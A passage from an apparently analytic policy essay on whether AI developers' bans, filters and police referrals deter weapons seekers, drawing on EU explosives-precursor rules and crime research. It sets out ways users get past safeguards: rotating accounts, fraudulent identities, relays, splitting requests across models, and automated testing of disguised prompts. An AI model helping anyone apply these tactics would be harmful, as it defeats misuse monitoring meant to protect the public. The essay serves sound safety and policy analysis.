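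European experience is more direct evidence because the EU has had common rules since 2013. In 2018, when the European Commission proposed replacing the first version, it reported that the public had access to smaller amounts of precursors and that national authorities were receiving more reports of suspicious purchases, thefts and disappearances. But people were still making explosives from precursors. Attackers had used homemade explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017. In the 2019 regulation, the EU acknowledged that the old controls had "not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring explosives precursors".

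A rise in reports could mean that sellers are more alert, that more people are trying to make bombs, or that sellers are reporting harmless purchases to avoid penalties. Governments could help distinguish these explanations by publishing how many reports led to an investigation and how many the police dismissed. They could also send trained test buyers to shops and count how often staff ask questions, refuse a sale or report it.

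The number of attacks the controls prevent is much harder to measure. Suppose a country would normally have two homemade-bomb attacks a year, and new controls halve that rate. Over five years, the expected number falls from ten to five. But if attacks happen independently, there would be about a 7% chance of five or fewer in that time even if the controls did nothing. Police work and attackers' choice of weapons would also change over those years, so a fall in bombings could have other causes. The controls may therefore work well even if no one can prove it from the number of attacks.

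Bomb-makers can also switch to chemicals that the law doesn't cover. Under the EU regulation, the Commission can add a substance to the reportable list relatively quickly, but adding one to the restricted list takes new legislation. In the meantime, an individual country can impose its own restriction. According to the European Commission, drug networks increasingly get around controls by using "designer precursors", which have no known legitimate use outside research and innovation. A small group planning a bombing has less money for specially made chemicals, so substitution may be less of a problem for explosives than for drugs.

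Online marketplaces can't see whether a customer is nervous or understands the product, but they may be able to connect one customer's orders from several sellers. In November 2026, two European Parliament committees backed stricter rules for drug precursors by 85 votes to four. The rules would require marketplaces to verify sellers' authorisations before their listings appeared, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026). This would exclude some unauthorised sellers, but an authorised seller could still fail to notice a dangerous buyer.

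The European Commission is reviewing the explosives rules again. It held a public consultation between March and June 2025 and included the review in its counter-terrorism plans in February 2026. Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff*, a Norwegian page that follows the proposal, says the revision may cover other high-risk chemicals that people could use in attacks.

### How far the lessons apply to AI

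A chemical seller can train staff to recognise a fixed list of products. An AI developer can list some dangerous subjects, but a user who splits a project into harmless requests may never mention them. The closest equivalent to the seller's list would be a list of steps that hardly any legitimate user needs. Such a list may be feasible for some work on pathogens but probably not for rocket software.

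AI developers can make up for some of this with context. For example, the Moscow procurement manager's suppliers saw only a cover story, while Anthropic could also read the briefings that contradicted it. A developer may also see things a shop assistant rarely would, such as a user describing a failed test, revealing that an earlier explanation was false, or asking about the same device for months.

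But a customer who orders a restricted chemical has begun to acquire the means to do harm, while a novelist can ask a chatbot about a poison without trying to obtain it. The sellers' low threshold for reporting would therefore suit AI users best once they have started buying materials or building something. A user who says that a supplier refused an order and asks how to answer the supplier's questions may deserve a closer look, even without mentioning a victim.

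This approach might have led OpenAI to decide differently about the hundreds of people it banned over questions about poisons and biological weapons. A chemical seller in the EU that refuses a suspicious buyer must also report the attempt. If OpenAI had followed a similar rule, its reviewers would have had to decide whether there were reasonable grounds to suspect that a user was making a weapon, rather than whether an attack was imminent. Many of the users would probably still not have met that threshold.

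Licensing chemicals also resembles trusted access, since the public gets a weaker product and approved users can obtain a stronger one. The comparison supports giving AI users published criteria and a right of appeal, as the EU rules do for licence applicants. It also suggests that professional credentials are limited evidence of good intent. Breivik's farm made his purchases look normal, and a laboratory job could do the same for the requests of a scientist who meant harm. Sellers are supposed to check each unusual order against the customer's trade, even when they know the customer. AI developers would likewise need to keep checking whether approved users' work fits their stated purpose.

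A report about a chemical order usually contains little more than a name, a product and the reasons for suspicion. An AI developer may hold months of a user's private conversations, but it could keep its referrals similarly narrow by sending only the relevant exchanges at first. Police could then seek legal authority to obtain the rest.

A chemical seller's report could also prompt the police to ask AI developers about a named suspect, much as American investigators already ask banks. In the hypothetical case of the man planning to attack a public event, one odd order alone might not justify an investigation. But if a developer had banned him for seeking weapons help and had linked the account to his real name, the police would have a reason to investigate him before the other customers sellers had reported.

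## Whether enforcement deters capable and well-resourced weapons seekers

A ban may end a beginner's project, but a team with money, trained staff and spare accounts can plan for bans and switch accounts when they happen. The effect of enforcement on such a team is hard to judge, partly because people use "deter" to mean four different things.

Enforcement deters someone, in the strict sense, when fear of the consequences stops them from trying. Suppose the man planning to attack a public event reads that AI companies report users to the police, and so never asks his five questions. The developer has deterred him from using its service, but he may still build the device. If he asks and a filter or a ban prevents an answer, the developer has denied him help. If he gets the answer two weeks later from a new account, the developer has only delayed him. If a reviewer reads his questions and tells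 somebody who can act, enforcement has revealed the project, whether or not it slowed him down.

These effects can work against each other. A ban denies the user help, but it also stops the developer from seeing what the user is working on. Leaving the account open would reveal more, at the risk of helping the user. Switching a suspicious account to more cautious answers, as OpenAI can do, withholds some help while letting the developer keep watching. The number of banned accounts doesn't measure any of the four effects.

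### What a ban costs the user

A simple model with hypothetical numbers illustrates when bans become expensive. If a project needs *N* answers and each request has a chance *q* of causing a ban, the user will lose about *N* × *q* accounts. With 200 answers and a 5% chance, that is ten accounts. At $50 each, they cost $500, which is trivial for almost any serious project. If each account needs a verified identity, and a stolen or borrowed one costs $5,000, the total rises to $50,000.

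| Chance of a ban per request | Accounts lost | Cost at $50 each | Cost at $5,000 each | Chance of at least one ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | $500 | $50,000 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 1 | $50 | $5,000 | 63% |
| 0.05% | 0.1 | $5 | $500 | 10% |

The last column matters when a ban can have worse consequences than a lost account. If each request carries a 5% chance of a ban, the chance of making 200 requests without one is about one in 28,500. A user whose real name the developer knows and refers to the police should expect the police to visit. A user with false identity documents, or one whose own government pays for the work, risks losing only the accounts.

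The model treats every request as equally risky, but suspicion builds up over an account's history. A user could therefore lower the risk by moving to a new account every 20 requests, though a developer that linked the accounts could ban them all at once. For cases where a developer can't link them, Sun and colleagues suggest making each new identity costly, among other remedies. Chinese companies reached Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts, which shows that new identities are still far from costly, at least for a large organisation.

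### Bans as time added to an attack

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, measure the effect of a ban in time instead of money. Their hypothetical developer wants to show that its safeguards keep risk below a set level. Testers try to get a model to fulfil a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they need. The developer doesn't ban the testers, because constant bans would leave them little time to look for weaknesses. When they do something that would have earned a ban, the developer tells them and adds time to their recorded total.

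A separate "ban evaluation" determines how much time to add. In it, another team tries to get new accounts past the developer's identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use. Buying a stolen identity is presumably one of those methods, so the estimate is least reliable for the method a well-funded group might prefer.

The developer then works out how the added time changes the risk. Let *a* be the number of attempts a year, *D* the harm from a successful one, *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend. The expected harm each year is

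*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Without safeguards, an attacker who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another *E*(*r*) days, the attacker needs *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days to reach the same chance of success. The assistant's contribution to risk is *R* in a world with the safeguarded assistant minus *R* in a world without the assistant.

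In a hypothetical case, a user needs 200 answers and makes five requests a day, so the work takes 40 days. If the user loses ten accounts and needs three days to replace each one, it takes 70 days. If 30 of every 100 people who start would keep going for 40 days, but only 12 would for 70, the bans cut the number who get all their answers from 30 to 12 without any arrests. A salaried team with two years of funding would finish a month later, or on time if one member set up new accounts while the others worked.

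A delay that makes a beginner quit can therefore barely inconvenience a professional. Clymer and colleagues limit their argument to novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They describe it as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say that such a case is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests. They also assume that attackers send the safeguarded model the same requests, in the same order, that they would send an unguarded one. That assumption fails if an attacker splits up the requests or sends some of them to another model.

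The baseline, a world without the assistant, creates a further problem if it includes other AI models. As those models improve, attackers can achieve more without the assistant, so its measured contribution shrinks. A developer could then show that its own product adds little risk even as the total risk from AI keeps rising.

### Lone attackers: stopped or silenced

Bans are most likely to deter lone attackers, who risk arrest, have nobody to set up new accounts for them, and may need a lot of help. But a ban can also lead them to evade detection. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the attack. Others might stop describing their plans and ask only technical questions, or move to a service where nobody reviews conversations.

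Deterring a weapons seeker from asking for help still has some value if he has no good alternative. A beginner who is afraid to ask why a device failed has to work it out from books and videos, and may never manage it. But if he finds a permissive model that is nearly as good, he still gets most of the help, and the ban has removed the warning signs. For the few people who are truly dangerous, a ban without a referral can therefore be a poor trade-off.

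Most people who ask about poisons once and stop after a warning were probably never going to hurt anyone, so the fact that they stopped is weak evidence of deterrence. A comparison among people who had already begun to buy materials or run tests would be more useful, but a developer rarely sees enough of them to make one.

### Groups and state-supported scientists

ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis which argues that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but that governments mostly can't block a state programme this way and have to deter it. Losing a chatbot account won't deter a state. Exposure might, because a country that has joined the treaty against biological weapons has promised not to have a programme, and proof of one could bring sanctions. Enforcement can therefore help to deter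 states mainly by revealing what they are doing. That requires stronger evidence than Anthropic has published, since its biology cases are also compatible with ordinary research.

There is plenty of evidence that organised users persist. The operator of the virus researchers' platform came back within days, and Alibaba switched to a second pool of accounts. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which interrupted the design work, but the ban did not affect the finished system because it runs on the agency's own computers with a local model. Similarly, banning a weapons team that uses AI to write software would not disable the software once it worked.

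There is also evidence that enforcement has an effect. Anthropic's filters limited the bird flu researcher to its weakest models. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Anthropic reports that they chose these models expressly because they considered their safeguards weaker. Zhipu was training a model, not building a weapon, but its choice shows that a capable organisation will give up on a well-guarded model when a less guarded one is good enough.

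In both cases the filters were mainly responsible for the outcome, and the bans came later or played a minor part. People tend to overlook this when they cite such cases as successes for enforcement in general. The published cases contain much better evidence that strong filters can push capable users towards weaker models than that bans can keep those users away. Zhipu's move also suggests a cheap improvement, which is for companies to protect older models that are still useful as well as they protect their newest. Otherwise, determined users can switch to an older model without changing supplier.

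### Displacement to open-weight models

A user who can't get help from one company may try a more permissive one, or an open-weight model that runs on private computers. How much this undermines a ban depends partly on how far behind those models are, and estimates of that gap vary.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a general capability index. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten in its earlier tests.

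Those estimates may be too short. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, across 17 benchmarks. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably the better guide to new problems such as those in a weapons project. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models, which would widen the gap but wouldn't change what a user loses when banned.

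The evidence for biology is thinner and older. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found in August 2025 that its open-weight model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of troubleshooting and practical know-how. The best models scored within five points of estimated expert performance, so the test may not have been able to show much difference between them.

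Since then the best closed models have improved a great deal. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 might help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons, but did not cross Anthropic's threshold for helping experts make new ones. Anthropic later said that Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks. On Raschka's general measure, open-weight models caught up with Fable 5 within six months. If they caught up as quickly in biology, an expert team that Anthropic blocked from using Fable 5 in June could have comparable help by December. Nobody has shown that open-weight models do catch up that quickly in biology, and their makers can leave dangerous biology out of the training data.

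Open-weight models also refuse less often. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models with questions on dangerous biology. The most cautious model refused almost all of them, while the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half. Refusals matter mainly for beginners, because a skilled team can remove them with further training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore argues that people should judge such a model by what a well-resourced user could get it to do after further training, not by how it behaves on release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

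A ban can delay a project by more or less time than the gap between models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the lag between releases, the time a particular user needs to find a substitute, and the time until somebody can carry out an attack. Suppose a two-year project would take 30% less time with the best closed model and 25% less with the best open-weight one. A ban that moved the team from the closed model to the open-weight one would delay the project by about five weeks. If only the closed model could do an essential step, the team would have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up, which could take most of a year. A beginner who can't set up a large model might never switch, though companies that rent out access to open-weight models make switching easier.

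A team can also move only the incriminating parts of its work, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Its account with the stricter developer will then look more innocent than before. Bomb-makers exploit a similar gap when they switch to unregulated chemicals.

Enforcement might slow displacement by keeping open-weight models further behind. In Anthropic's research, a model trained on another model's answers could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when few of the answers concerned those subjects, and the original model's safeguards did not carry over. If Chinese developers depend on such answers, banning their accounts could delay a weapons team's access to an equivalent model it can download. Anthropic has a commercial reason to make this argument, and nobody has published an estimate of how long that delay would be.

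### Lessons from extremist accounts and from policing

Social networks have removed extremists for years, and researchers have studied the effects. In a 2016 study published by George Washington University, J.M. Berger and Heather Perez followed English-speaking Islamic State supporters on Twitter. Users who kept coming back after suspensions lost large numbers of followers, and the suspensions held down the network's activity. Maura Conway and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Disrupting Daesh* (2017), but noted that supporters had moved to Telegram, a messaging service that was then more tolerant of them.

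Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) studied two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers. In one, a forum for Donald Trump supporters, users who moved showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation than before.

These studies probably make bans look more effective than they would be against weapons seekers. A propagandist loses an audience with each banned account, but someone who wants technical answers can save them and get equally good ones from a new account. Reseller relays are more like propagandists because their customers are something like followers. The platform that served virologists had dozens of customers who disliked interruptions, so repeated bans might ruin its business even if they never stopped a particular scientist.

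In a 2013 review of decades of studies, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. For an AI developer, this suggests that better detection would deter more people than harsher penalties for the few it finds. It also suggests telling users that reviewers look at whole accounts, since a check can't deter people who don't know about it. The developer can do this while keeping its thresholds secret.

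But Nagin was writing about the chance of arrest, and most banned users lose only access to a product. The research also concerns ordinary crimes by people who live under the law that punishes them. A scientist working on a secret programme for their own government has no reason to expect arrest by the local police. Even if an American company had a 90% chance of detecting that scientist, the only consequence might be having to find another account.

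Criminologists have also found that displacement is less common than people tend to assume. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder, such as better locks or lighting. Crime appeared to move elsewhere in about a quarter of the comparisons, and nearby areas benefited about as often. Many offenders take an opportunity in front of them and don't look for another. An impulsive user who asks about a poison may behave this way, but a funded team is unlikely to, since it can open another chatbot in minutes.

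### The case that enforcement works despite evasion

Evading detection often hinders users in ways that a count of bans doesn't show. A user who hides what a piece of software is for can't tell the model which problem matters, so the advice is likely to be worse. Splitting work over many sessions means explaining the background again each time, or leaving it out. Relays add a middleman who may record everything, resell it or secretly pass requests to a different model. These workarounds take up the time of skilled people, who would be harder for most weapons programmes to replace than a $50 account.

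Persistence is also evidence that the alternatives are worse. The virus researchers' platform fought to regain access to Claude, and the Yemeni rocket builders worked around its refusals, even though open-weight models were free to download. These users knew their own needs, so their judgment that Claude was worth the trouble is better evidence of its value to them than any benchmark score. If the best closed models give them something they can't easily get elsewhere, then blocking their access, even part of the time, must hinder them.

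Long projects also give the developer more chances to detect the user. Someone who makes a mistake in 1% of requests will make two on average in 200 requests, and a single mistake may expose the rest of the project, as the Moscow procurement manager's briefings did. Governments that learn of a project this way can act even if the user evades the ban.

### The case that it mainly catches the careless

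Nearly all the evidence comes from people a developer caught, often after they had revealed too much, so it can't show that enforcement affects careful teams. Sun and colleagues' proof implies that when accounts leave no useful link, better software alone won't make up for its absence.

Bans may even make the remaining users harder to find. An organised group can infer from each ban that something it did was visible, and it can use cheap accounts to learn which behaviour to avoid. Russian spies in one of Anthropic's hacking cases had automated a version of this. Their AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. A group could test disguised requests in much the same way and would lose only a few accounts.

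The most capable teams also have the strongest reasons to avoid AI services run by American companies. A state programme that fears American intelligence would be reckless to describe its work to one of them. It can run an open-weight model on its own network, as the Chinese developer of the radar-jamming software did alongside Claude. If it uses only open-weight models from the start, enforcement keeps it a few months behind the latest AI and reveals nothing about its work.

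The two arguments partly concern different people. The first is convincing for teams that want the newest closed models and need repeated access to them. The second is stronger for teams that value secrecy more than the last few months of AI progress, which may include the most dangerous programmes. There is no good evidence that a ban has led anyone in either group to abandon a weapon.

### Data that would decide

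Developers could start by publishing what they know about how many banned users they recognise returning within 30 or 90 days, how long those users take to regain access and whether they get the same quality of help. These figures would miss anyone who returned unrecognised, so a ban evaluation like the one Clymer and colleagues describe would be a useful check. Hired testers could measure the money and hours needed to replace a banned account, with one team playing a novice and another a well-funded organisation.

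Grey-market prices would be another sign. If bans and identity checks make access scarce, resellers should charge more for it. A developer could randomly select some suspected relays to face identity checks a month before the others, then compare prices and returning traffic. That would be easier to justify than leaving suspected bomb-makers unbanned for an experiment.

A test of how much a ban denies experts should have groups of them attempt the same safe but demanding tasks with the best closed model, the best open-weight model after further training, or no model. If the open-weight group did nearly as well as the closed-model group, banning an expert from the closed model would achieve little. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends making such an estimate for each group of users, and identifying the substitutes available to that group and the defences that others could put in place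 during the delay. A three-month delay is much more useful if somebody finishes a vaccine or improves DNA screening in that time.

The best evidence on careful users would come from weapons projects that police or inspectors uncover without a developer's help. Investigators could check seized devices for use of AI and ask the developers what they had noticed. Suppose they examined 50 such projects and found that 20 had used one developer's model, and that the developer had flagged four of those. It would have detected 20% of the projects that used its model, though the rate would probably be lower among projects that the police had also missed. Investigators could also ask the people involved whether they had considered using an AI model and decided that the risk was too great, which developers can't learn from their own records.
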